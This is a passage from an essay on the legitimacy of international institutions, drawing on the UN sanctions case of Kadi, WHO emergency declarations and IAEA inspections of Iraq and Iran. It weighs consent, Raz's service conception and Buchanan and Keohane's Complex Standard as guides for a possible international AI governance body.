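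The system remains in use. The committee added another man to the list in March 2026 (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry*, 2026), and the Ombudsperson's mandate runs until 17 June 2027 (United Nations, *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*, 2024). Requests have become less frequent, and the Ombudsperson received none between late March and late September 2024 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). The Council can also remove people by political decision, as it did with Syria's new president in November 2025. Delegates welcomed his removal as a help to the country's economic recovery (VisionFund, 2025).

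### The case for consent, and four objections

On the consent account, a treaty body has only the authority that states gave it. This is also roughly how international law works. States must keep their treaties, and if a treaty requires them to obey a body, they must do so as long as it stays within its powers. Customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and regard as binding, depends on a sort of silent consent, since a state that persistently objects to a customary rule can escape it. Only *jus cogens* applies regardless of what states have agreed.

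Unlike the popes' argument from need, consent also settles which of two rival agencies a government must obey, namely the one it joined. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few theorists, if any, think a state's consent is enough by itself, and Kadi's case helps to explain why. Saudi Arabia, where he lived, had accepted the Charter, but Kadi himself had never consented to the Council's power to freeze his money.

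Defenders of consent reply that governments agree on behalf of their people, but many governments do not represent their people. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights is not legitimate, and so cannot pass legitimacy on to an international body. Even a democratic government answers only to its own voters, although its decisions in such a body may harm people elsewhere. Christiano replies that states, despite their faults, respond to the people who live in them better than any other institution in the international system does. This is a good reason to work through states, but it does not mean that the people a dictator rules have consented to what he agrees to.

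States also bargain from very unequal positions. A small, poor country usually loses more than a large, rich one if talks fail, and it can't afford as many lawyers and experts. At San Francisco, many smaller states disliked the veto, but the great powers made clear there would be no Charter without it. Dozens of today's members were colonies then and later joined on terms they had no part in writing. Their agreement still had some value, since weak states often have more to fear from powerful ones acting outside institutions than inside them. But if a country signs because staying out would be ruinous, its signature is weak evidence that the terms are fair. A country that could get advanced AI chips only by joining an AI treaty would be in the same position.

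States consent once, but the body they consented to keeps changing. The Council aimed its first sanctions under Resolution 1267 at the rulers of Afghanistan. After they fell, it continued the sanctions against people with no link to any particular territory, and in 2012 a United Nations special rapporteur described the system as a permanent tool of counter-terrorism. The Council also changed the rules for ending the sanctions. It set the measures of December 2000 to last twelve months unless it renewed them, but in January 2002 it provided that after twelve months it would either continue or improve them. A permanent member can end a measure of the earlier kind by vetoing its renewal, but it can keep a measure with no end date in force by vetoing its removal.

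Members can't easily withdraw their consent. The Charter contains no procedure for leaving, and an amendment binds every member once two thirds of them, including all five permanent members of the Council, have ratified it. To some extent, states agreed to this flexibility from the start, since a body that deals with threats to peace has to be able to respond to new ones. But the vaguer the original promise, the harder it is to infer from it whether states agreed to a particular use of the power. Some theorists would therefore have states reaffirm their consent at intervals, which would be a sensible minimum for an AI body, whose subject changes from month to month.

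The last objection is that requiring consent gives too much protection to states that refuse. A government may stay out of a valuable institution from spite, or because it wants to keep doing what the institution would prevent. Buchanan and Keohane point out that requiring unanimous consent would give tyrannies a veto over what counts as legitimate. Democracies can abuse a veto too. If a democracy is fighting an unjust war, its opposition does not discredit an institution that exists to restrain such wars.

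### Christiano's repair

Tom Christiano tries to keep what is right in the consent account while meeting these objections. He holds that an international institution is legitimate to the extent that states consented to it after fair negotiation, that those states are highly representative of their people (which mostly means democratic), and that the institution does not systematically undermine basic human interests and rights. Other states must respect a state's refusal to join if it rests on reasonable disagreement, but they need not respect a refusal that is unreasonable or irrational.

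The principle rests on a view of international society as an association of representative states that pursue certain goals together because morality requires it, including protecting human rights, running a fair economic system and avoiding severe common harms such as environmental disaster. States may bargain over how to reach these goals, but they may not disregard them. Critics may object that many governments are unrepresentative and that fair negotiations are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests accepting that the present system is therefore not very legitimate, though it may have some legitimacy. The Security Council would do poorly by this standard, because the permanent members' privileges are hard to defend as the result of fair negotiation.

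A harder problem is who decides that a refusal is unreasonable. One government might reject a limit on AI training because its scientists dispute the evidence of danger. Another might accept the evidence but hope to overtake its rivals while they hold back. Christiano's principle would protect the first refusal and not the second. But both governments will give the same reasons in public, and the states judging their sincerity will usually be those that want the treaty. The principle would be much easier to apply if a body that both sides trusted had already assessed the evidence.

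Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, opposes a world parliament, as Christiano does, but for a different reason. Christiano stresses that people in different countries have very unequal stakes in common decisions, and that a world parliament could leave some groups in a permanent minority. Lefkowitz thinks we should first ask whether people need common rules at all. If they can treat one another justly by limiting their dealings, they may decline to share rules without wronging anyone. A common market is optional in this sense, but a ban on aggressive war and rules about cross-border pollution are not.

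This helps with the problem of unreasonable refusals, because a state needs no special excuse for staying out of an optional scheme, such as a treaty for pooling computing power. Limits on AI training that could cause a catastrophe abroad would be more like rules on pollution, and a state that rejected them would owe its neighbours some other way of keeping them safe.

The two philosophers disagree more sharply about institutions that nobody agreed to on fair terms. Christiano allows that such an institution may produce decent results if it has good safeguards, and that we may often have reason to go along with it. But he denies that this gives us a reason to comply when we think it is mistaken. Lefkowitz replies that he "makes the perfect enemy of the good". Officials generally know little about people in other countries and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens. A flawed international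 rule may still correct some of that bias, so governments that follow it even when they disagree may treat foreigners more justly than governments that trust their own judgment. Governments owe this obedience to the people it protects rather than to the institution.

Lefkowitz's position is more convincing for existing institutions, since it would be strange if no treaty body could give governments any reason to defer to it until the whole world negotiated fairly. But he also requires that people have some way to tell that an institution is making an honest effort to be just, and he thinks Buchanan and Keohane's Complex Standard describes safeguards that could show this. The committee that listed Kadi had almost none of these safeguards. Even if nearly all its listings were correct, governments carrying them out had little evidence of this beyond the committee's word.

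### Do states care about authority?

Realists, who think states care above all about outdoing their rivals, would say this debate overestimates what authority can do. They expect democracies to behave no differently from dictatorships and regard cooperation between states as fragile and often only for show. Some add that moral ideals make matters worse, citing the Thirty Years War and the wars of the French Revolution as evidence that states fighting for a cause are more destructive than states pursuing their interests.

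Much of the sanctions list's history fits this view. The United States had frozen Kadi's assets five days before the committee listed him, and no permanent member had an interest in protecting suspected financiers of al-Qaida. We can therefore learn little about the Council's authority from how quickly Europe followed. The Council removed Syria's president from the list when governments wanted to do business with him.

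Realists have a harder time explaining what happened after 2008. European governments had argued in court that judges had no right to interfere. When they lost, they complied with the ruling, although it set back their own security policy, and the Security Council gave up some of its members' control over the list. A realist can answer that the stakes were low and that the Council was protecting a useful tool from further defeats in court. That is plausible, so Kadi's case can't show how states would behave if the stakes were high. Governments that believed advanced AI would decide the balance of power might well ignore a court or treaty body's rulings on AI, even if they would obey it in a case about one man's bank accounts.

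### Authorities that answer to one another

Between 2008 and 2012, a member state such as Sweden faced conflicting demands from two authorities. The Security Council required it to keep Kadi's money frozen, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gave that duty priority. The Court of Justice held that Europe could freeze the money only under a law that respected his rights. Each was supreme within its own legal order, and no higher court had authority over both. In 2005, the lower court had ruled that the Council's demands took priority.

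The philosopher Nicole Roughan thinks it is a mistake to look for the supreme authority among bodies with overlapping powers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, such bodies exercise authority legitimately only if they keep consulting each other in a way that improves both sides' directives. Declaring one of them supreme could do harm by ending that consultation.

The Kadi case gives her view some support. The European judges identified particular faults in the committee's procedure, and the Council corrected several through the Ombudsperson. The judges in turn accepted surprise freezes and secret evidence, which the fight against terrorism may require. The Council would have had less reason to change anything if the judges had deferred completely, as the lower court did, and governments would probably have resisted if the judges had claimed the power to strike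 down the Council's resolutions. The Council had begun to reform the procedure in 2006, though, so the judgments were not the only cause.

Still, this was a strange kind of consultation, because the judges insisted on the independence of their own legal order and left the Council to draw its own conclusions instead of negotiating with it. Roughan's condition is also hard to apply, because each side can accuse the other of not listening, and somebody has to decide what happens to the sanctioned person in the meantime.

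Kadi waited eleven years for the committee to take him off its list. An AI company ordered to stop training would probably not survive a wait that long, and if the danger were real, letting the company continue while courts and agencies exchanged views would be too dangerous for the public. An AI body would need a procedure like the one the Court of Justice accepted for freezing assets, in which the order takes effect at once and an independent judge sees the evidence soon afterwards.

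## Health emergencies declared by the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, can declare a disease outbreak an international emergency. It can then advise governments how to respond but, unlike the Security Council, cannot order them to. Each government chooses whether to follow the advice or trust its own doctors and officials. Joseph Raz's service conception of authority is about this kind of choice, between one's own judgment and that of somebody who may know better.

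### Who decides, and what a declaration does

The power to declare an emergency comes from the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. The World Health Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopts the Regulations. They then legally bind every member that does not object by a deadline, even if its government never signed them.

One official, the Director-General, decides whether to declare an emergency. The Assembly elects the Director-General, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former health minister of Ethiopia, has held the post since 2017. Under the Regulations as amended in 2024, an event qualifies as an emergency only if it is extraordinary, puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially requires a coordinated international response (WHO, *Notification to States Parties of amendments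 to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024).

The Director-General consults the affected country and takes advice from an Emergency Committee of experts. The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a standing list, and they should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. That country may put its case to the committee but may not delay the meeting. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice along with information from the states concerned, a decision guide annexed to the Regulations, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to international traffic.

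After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which may include screening travellers, quarantining them or refusing them entry. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. A government may take stricter measures if it bases them on scientific principles and the available evidence, and if no milder measure would protect health as well. If it turns travellers or goods away, or holds them for more than 24 hours, the Regulations generally require it to tell WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. WHO may ask the government to reconsider but cannot penalise it for refusing.

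### Two divided committees

The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. Tedros reconvened it the next day, after China had announced new restrictions in Wuhan. According to WHO (2020), Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, and the virus was spreading between people. Several members still thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the Regulations allowed only a yes or no answer. The committee advised against a declaration and asked WHO to consider creating an intermediate level of alert.

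When the committee met again on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and 18 other countries had 83 cases in total. The virus had passed from person to person in three of those countries. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) reports that the committee now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria for an emergency, and Tedros declared one. The committee also praised China's "commitment to transparency" and recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, and many other governments also imposed restrictions.

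An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also found that many governments waited through February, after the declaration on 30 January. The eight-day delay therefore counts against the committee's judgment, but an earlier declaration might not have changed much.

The Director-General declared mpox, then known as monkeypox, an emergency without the committee's agreement. In June 2022 the committee had advised against a declaration, and PAHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) records that Tedros accepted the advice. By the time the committee met again on 21 July, reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 14,500, in 72 countries. The members did not reach a consensus. Tedros told a press conference (WHO transcript, 2022) that nine had opposed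 a declaration and six had supported it, compared with eleven and three in June. He stressed that these counts were informal because the committee only advises.

The committee's report, which WHO (2022) published with the decision, gives both sides' arguments. Members who favoured a declaration thought the outbreak plainly met all three criteria. They argued that cases were rising in more and more countries, the virus was spreading in ways nobody fully understood, and few people still had immunity from smallpox vaccination. They expected a declaration to bring money, political attention and fairer access to vaccines. Members who opposed it pointed out that WHO's risk assessment had not changed since June. They argued that the disease was rarely severe, that the outbreak seemed to be levelling off in some countries, and that targeted measures might stop it because nearly all the patients were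 men who had sex with men. They also feared that a declaration would increase stigma, especially where homosexuality is a crime, and create demand for scarce vaccines among people who did not need them.

The two groups were partly answering different questions. The criteria concern the outbreak, but much of the case against a declaration was about the harm it might do. Epidemiologists have no special skill in weighing stigma against publicity. Both sides also claimed to speak for the same patients. Supporters cited appeals from leaders of gay communities in several countries, while opponents cited communities that wanted to minimize stigma.

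Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July and described himself as a "tie-breaker". The committee had split nine to six, which isn't a tie, so the description fits only if a committee without a consensus has given no advice. His emergencies director, Mike Ryan, defended the decision on that basis. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee* dates the end of the emergency to 11 May 2023. Cases had fallen steeply by then, but many men at risk had changed their behaviour or received a vaccine, so it is hard to say how much the declaration contributed.

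In May 2026 Tedros acted even more independently, declaring an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before he had convened a committee. No Director-General had done this before (WHO, 2026). He had consulted both countries' health ministers, and the committee endorsed his decision two days later. Article 12 of the Regulations can be read as permitting this, since it requires a Director-General who agrees with the affected states to seek the committee's advice only on the recommendations. But it also lists the committee's advice among the things to consider before declaring an emergency. By mid-November there had been more than 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026), which makes his haste look justified.

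### Raz's service conception

Raz wanted to explain how it can be rational to do what someone else says when one could decide for oneself. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he used the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should decide based on the reasons that already apply to them, such as what each has promised the other. Once the arbitrator has decided, they should act on the decision rather than on their own views of those reasons, since otherwise going to an arbitrator would be pointless.

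He generalised the example in three theses:

- The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs and that bear on what they should do.
- The normal justification thesis holds that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
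- The pre-emption thesis holds that a directive from an authority is not one more reason to add to the others. It replaces some of them.

These reasons include duties to other people as well as one's own interests, so an authority may serve its subjects by telling them to make a sacrifice. Raz also set what philosophers call the independence condition, which requires that deciding the matter correctly be more important than deciding it for oneself. For example, a computer program might choose better spouses than most people do, but people have good reason to make that choice themselves.

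A health ministry in a small country with few specialists may have to decide whether to stop flights from a country with an outbreak. It has reasons to protect its own people, to keep trade going and to avoid punishing a neighbour for honestly reporting a disease. WHO is better placed to judge how these reasons apply, because it receives reports from many governments, and the Regulations forbid it to share some of these reports widely until the danger reaches a certain level. Ministers are also under pressure to look decisive. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) advised that border closures usually come from fear, and that they push travellers towards crossings that nobody monitors.

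WHO satisfies the normal justification thesis if following its advice would lead this ministry to better decisions over the years. The ministry should then let that advice settle the question of flights. If it added the advice to its own reading of the same case numbers, it would count those numbers twice.

A ministry with better local information than WHO may have less reason to defer to it. Raz thought that authority varies from person to person, so an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. Nigeria had recorded a little over 800 cases of mpox between 2017 and July 2022, and its representatives presented no evidence of sexual transmission to the committee. If WHO had sent every country the advice it designed for Europe, Nigerian officials would have had good reason to trust their own records about who was at risk. WHO avoided much of this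 problem by giving different advice to different groups of countries.

But good local information improves only some of a ministry's decisions. Nigerian officials may know best who catches mpox in Lagos without knowing how an export ban on vaccines would affect Peru. Ministries are also poor judges of whether they know better, and those with the least expertise may be the most confident. A record of past decisions is better evidence than a ministry's confidence. Raz added that a subject can sometimes spot a clear mistake without repeating the authority's full reasoning. If WHO recommended a test that a country's laboratory knew could not detect the local strain of Ebola, the laboratory should say so and use another test. A large mistake about the likely course of an epidemic is much harder to recognise, and a ministry that reconsidered the whole question whenever it suspected one would lose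 the benefit of having an authority.

The independence condition also limits what WHO may settle. During the 2026 outbreak, WHO advised Uganda to consider postponing mass gatherings, and Uganda's government postponed the annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract two million people. WHO's experts could estimate how many infections this would prevent, but Ugandans have reason to decide for themselves how much a religious festival matters, even if they decide badly. Lockdowns and school closures raise the same issue, since the right decision depends partly on what people are willing to give up.

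### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people does not give someone authority over them. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and imagines someone replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient who ignores a good doctor's advice is being foolish, but the doctor has no right to the patient's obedience. Estlund thinks authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

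The committee's nine-to-six split over mpox illustrates his point. Governments that agreed WHO should choose the best experts could still disagree about which side to trust. A government could also accept everything WHO said about how a virus spreads but deny that this knowledge gave WHO any right to decide who may cross its borders.

One reply from followers of Raz relies on the independence condition. In *The Legitimacy of International Law* (2010), John Tasioulas applies the service conception to international law and argues that expertise alone isn't enough, because states should decide some matters for themselves even if they make some mistakes. International law may therefore have authority over only some states, or only on some subjects. This answers the fear that the service conception would let experts run everything. It doesn't fully answer Estlund, who would still ask what gives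 experts the right to decide the subjects where getting the right answer matters most.

Samantha Besson argues in *The Authority of International Law* (2009) that a state's freedom to decide is valuable mainly because of what it does for the people who live there. On this view, a government cannot claim the same right to make its own mistakes that a patient has. Besson also thinks that people who disagree but need common rules have reason to settle them in a way that treats everyone as an equal. A fair procedure is then part of what people's reasons require, and an authority has to show more than that it knows better. This account comes closer to meeting Estlund's demand, but it is less simple than Raz's. It is also harder for WHO to satisfy, because the Director-General answers to an assembly of governments, not all of which answer to their people, and picks the experts who give the advice.

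Allen Buchanan makes a related argument about human rights bodies. He thinks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that outside bodies can act as a backup when a state fails to protect rights it already recognises, and that they gain legitimacy themselves by making states more legitimate in this way. WHO could do something similar for patients whose own government would rather ignore them. In 2022 it recommended that governments, including those that imprison gay men, protect the rights and privacy of people with mpox.

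These replies show that a government may have a duty to follow WHO's advice. But it would owe that duty to the people the advice protects, not to WHO, as Lefkowitz holds for international institutions in general. Estlund's objection is weak against WHO's recommendations, because WHO does not claim to be anyone's boss when it makes them. The objection would be much stronger against a body that could enforce its emergency decisions, such as an agency with the power to shut down an AI project.

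### New rules and old fears about sovereignty

After the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO's members negotiated two changes to the system. The first was a set of amendments to the Regulations, which the Assembly adopted in June 2024 and which took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt economies, and needs rapid international action. The new level is above the existing one, whereas the COVID-19 committee had asked for an intermediate level below it. The amendments also require WHO to help countries get medicines and vaccines, and they set up a committee of all the states to support compliance, but it may not punish anyone.

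The second was the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty on preventing pandemics and sharing vaccines and other medical products, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025. Many people feared that it would let WHO impose lockdowns, so the negotiators included a clause on national sovereignty. Under this clause, nothing in the agreement gives WHO or its Director-General authority to direct or change a country's laws or policies, or to require a country to ban travellers, mandate vaccines or impose lockdowns.

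The clause has not been enough to bring the agreement into force. Governments cannot sign it until they settle an annex on how countries that share samples of dangerous viruses will benefit from the resulting vaccines. A dispute about fairness between rich and poor countries is delaying the agreement. WHO (2026) reported in July that talks on the annex would continue, and in November Tedros was still urging countries to finish, according to Euronews' *WHO chief* (2026).

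The United States took no part in the final talks. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order to withdraw from WHO, which took effect a year later. In the order, he accused WHO of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic, failing to reform and failing to show that it was independent of its members' political influence. He also complained that the United States paid far more than China, which has a much larger population. In July 2025 the American government also rejected the amended Regulations. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio said that the amendments used vague terms, had received too little public discussion, and could let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions.

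The last claim is wrong. The amended Regulations still define WHO's recommendations as non-binding and recognise each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The complaint about vague terms is more reasonable. A government that promises to "collaborate" and to promote "solidarity" does not know exactly what others will later expect of it, and advice that is not legally binding can still be politically difficult to refuse.

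### What a powerful state's exit shows

The American withdrawal reduced WHO's support. The United States had been its largest donor, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Whether the withdrawal also bears on WHO's right to guide governments depends on which account of authority one accepts.

On the consent account, a state that leaves WHO is no longer bound by most of what it agreed to, while the remaining states are bound as before. Rejecting the amendments broke no rule, because the Regulations provide a procedure for doing so. The service conception gives a different answer, because a government that leaves WHO still has its reasons to stop an epidemic. If following WHO's advice on some subject would make Americans safer, the withdrawal did not change that. The United States has many experts of its own, so it may resemble Raz's pharmacologist on questions such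 as vaccine design, but this is less likely for outbreaks in countries whose governments report to WHO.

A member's reasons for leaving can be better evidence than the exit itself. One way to assess them is to ask whether they would also give other members a reason to stop trusting the body. The complaint about payments would not. If the United States paid too much compared with China, it had a case for a smaller bill, but that gives Kenya's health ministry no reason to doubt WHO's advice on Ebola. The complaint about political influence is much more serious. If WHO softened its advice to please China, every ministry that relied on that advice in January 2020 made worse decisions as a result, and the normal justification thesis would fail for all of them.

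The evidence on this is mixed. WHO cannot enter a country without its government's permission, so it has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with governments that hold information it needs. The committee's praise for China's transparency, at a time when outsiders could not check it, is consistent with that incentive. But the committee's members also had another reason to hesitate on 22 January, since very few cases had appeared outside China. The quick declaration in 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because the Congolese and Ugandan governments agreed with it. A better test would be an emergency that a powerful government wanted to keep quiet.

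Under Christiano's principle, other states would have to respect a state's decision to leave if it rested on reasonable disagreement. Doubts about WHO's independence could justify leaving, but the mistaken claim about lockdowns could not. Even if a state had good reasons to leave, diseases would still cross its borders, and on Lefkowitz's view it would have a duty to warn its neighbours about outbreaks in some other reliable way.

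If WHO loses support, it can over time also lose its right to authority. Its scientific findings are just as true without the United States, provided WHO can still collect the data. Its advice on borders depends more on support, because it works only if most governments follow it. A country that promptly reports an outbreak risks having others close their borders to it, and if large economies regularly do so, the next country will have less reason to report. WHO would then have less information, and governments would have less to gain from listening to it.

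## Nuclear inspection as a model for AI

WHO mostly has to rely on what governments tell it about an outbreak, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can send inspectors. They measure a country's nuclear material and test for traces of anything its government has left out, so other governments have more than its word that it isn't building a bomb. Since 2023 the heads of several AI companies have suggested that the world may need a similar agency for AI. The IAEA gave judgements on Iraq just before the 2003 war and on Iran just before the 2025 war.

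### How the Agency gets its powers

The Agency's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force in 1957. Inspectors can enter a member country's nuclear plants only under a separate agreement, called a safeguards agreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party to the treaty without nuclear weapons to conclude one. Under this agreement, the government declares all its nuclear material, and the Agency checks the declaration.

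According to UN Geneva (2025), the Agency uses inspections, monitoring equipment, satellite images and environmental samples. To take a sample, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which can find particles of processed uranium years after the processing equipment is gone.

For decades inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had regularly visited. The Agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice. Most states have accepted it. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

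The inspectors work for a Director General, currently the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, who answers to a Board of Governors of 35 states. The outgoing Board picks 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. No state has a veto. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* sets out the procedure for non-compliance. Inspectors must report it to the Director General, who must report it to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it must tell the Agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. By 2022 the Board had made such a finding against only six states.

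The Agency can withdraw technical help from a state and suspend its membership privileges, but it cannot fine a government or close a plant. Its inspectors need epistemic authority because their work depends on others believing their findings. The Board applies a rule to those findings, and only the Security Council can issue an order based on the result.

### The stronger body that states refused

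The United States had first proposed a much more powerful body. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

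The Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first, and it would not give up its veto. On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where it could not pass without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

John XXIII's argument from need fits the plan well. The danger was worldwide, and nearly everyone on the Commission agreed about it. But the plan would have required the weaker side to open its territory to inspectors while the stronger side kept its weapons for the time being, and historians still argue over whether Washington expected Moscow to accept. The agency that states created eleven years later left nuclear programmes in national hands and only inspected them.

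### What the inspectors said about Iraq

In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. The IAEA's inspections ran from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003 (IAEA, 2003). The Agency looked for a nuclear programme, while a separate UN team looked for chemical and biological weapons. After sixty days Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Council that his inspectors had so far found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) reports that he thought they could give "credible assurance" within a few months if Iraq cooperated, and that he called those months a "valuable investment".

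On 7 March he reported that the inspectors had carried out 218 inspections and still had no evidence or "plausible indication" of a revived programme. A central claim of the United States and Britain was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. He said the documents behind this claim were "in fact not authentic", as quoted by Dawn. A State Department official told VOA that this did not undercut the overall credibility of the American charges. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme after 1991.

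On this question, a small team of inspectors was right and governments with far larger intelligence services were wrong. A government would have reached a better answer by deferring to the inspectors than by trusting its own analysts, which meets the test in Raz's normal justification thesis. The same agency had missed Iraq's earlier programme, but by 2003 it had much wider rights of access. The difference in results suggests that an inspectorate's credibility depends heavily on how much its inspectors are allowed to see.

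The State Department official had a point too. Inspectors were the right people to judge whether Iraq had a nuclear programme, but the decision to invade also depended on the other charges and on how much risk to accept, and ElBaradei had no special standing on that decision. When he recommended waiting a few more months, he was already going a little beyond his findings, because the value of waiting depends on what one thinks of war.

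### The finding against Iran

The second judgement took much longer. Since 2019 the Agency had been asking Iran to explain uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment, and Grossi delivered it on 31 May 2025. He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites that had been part of a secret programme, which lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had later stored material or contaminated equipment from that programme at one of the sites, Turquzabad, until 2018, and the Agency did not know where the items had gone. Unless Iran gave better answers, Grossi could not give an assurance that its programme was exclusively peaceful.

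On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which found that these failures amounted to non-compliance. The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted it. According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 states voted for it, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

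The laboratory can establish that a particle of uranium came from human activity. Inspectors then use some judgement to decide whether a government's explanation for it is "technically credible". The Board had to make a different kind of decision, about how serious a failure must be to count as non-compliance and when to announce it. A government on the Board could accept every technical finding and still vote no. In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, Kelsey Davenport called the evidence of violations clear but advised against a censure while the United States and Iran were negotiating, because Iran was likely to retaliate and the talks might collapse.

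People also confused Grossi's statement that he could not assure anyone the programme was peaceful with a claim that Iran was building a bomb, which he had not made. Davenport quotes his report as finding "no credible indications" of an ongoing secret programme of the earlier kind. LaPresse (2025) reported that he repeated the point on 18 June, after the bombing had started. In a CNN interview, quoted in News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report ‘hardly’ justification for attack on Iran*, he called military action "a political decision" that had nothing to do with the Agency's findings.

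Iran blamed the Agency anyway. In a written reply to the report, which the Agency circulated, Iran questioned Grossi's impartiality. It also pointed out that the NPT does not forbid enriching uranium to 60 per cent and that the Agency had been monitoring this work. Both points were fair, but neither accounted for the material at Turquzabad. After the strikes, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

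UN sanctions returned in September 2025 because European governments used a procedure from the 2015 nuclear deal, not because of the Board's finding. Under that procedure, the old sanctions came back unless the Security Council voted to stop them. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep them off.

The Board itself took more than a year to report Iran to the Council. It voted to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China, which can veto any Council action, joined Iran in objecting that the referral "lacks a legal basis" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Board had also referred Iran to the Council twenty years earlier, and the Council then imposed sanctions. The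 Agency followed much the same procedure both times, so the difference in outcome had little to do with the quality of its evidence.

In late 2026 inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran told the Agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States and Israel had already attacked again in February. Before the first strikes Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and nobody outside the country can say with confidence what has become of it.

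### The Complex Standard

Buchanan and Keohane's Complex Standard can help judge whether Iran had a reason to accept the Board's finding beyond fear of the consequences. They designed it for disputes like this one, in which people disagree about justice and outsiders cannot easily see how an institution works. Before proposing it, they reject two simpler tests.

One test of legitimacy is bare legality, which requires only that states created the institution by the proper legal procedure. The Agency would pass easily, but so would a body founded by governments that abuse their own people. The other test is global democracy, which would give everyone an equal say. Buchanan and Keohane think the conditions for it do not exist. A world federation would have to use existing states as its units, and many of them are undemocratic. Democracy also needs a free press, an active civil society and checks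 on officials. If we waited for all this at the world level, we would go without the benefits that only international institutions can provide.

Their own standard has five requirements:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should continue to consent to the institution. A few may stay out without making it illegitimate.
- The institution must be minimally acceptable morally, which means that it must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence.
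- It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into doubt if a clearly better alternative is feasible and not too costly to adopt.
- It must have integrity, so that its conduct does not differ grossly from its own procedures and stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.
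- It must give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and let them challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers to anyone.

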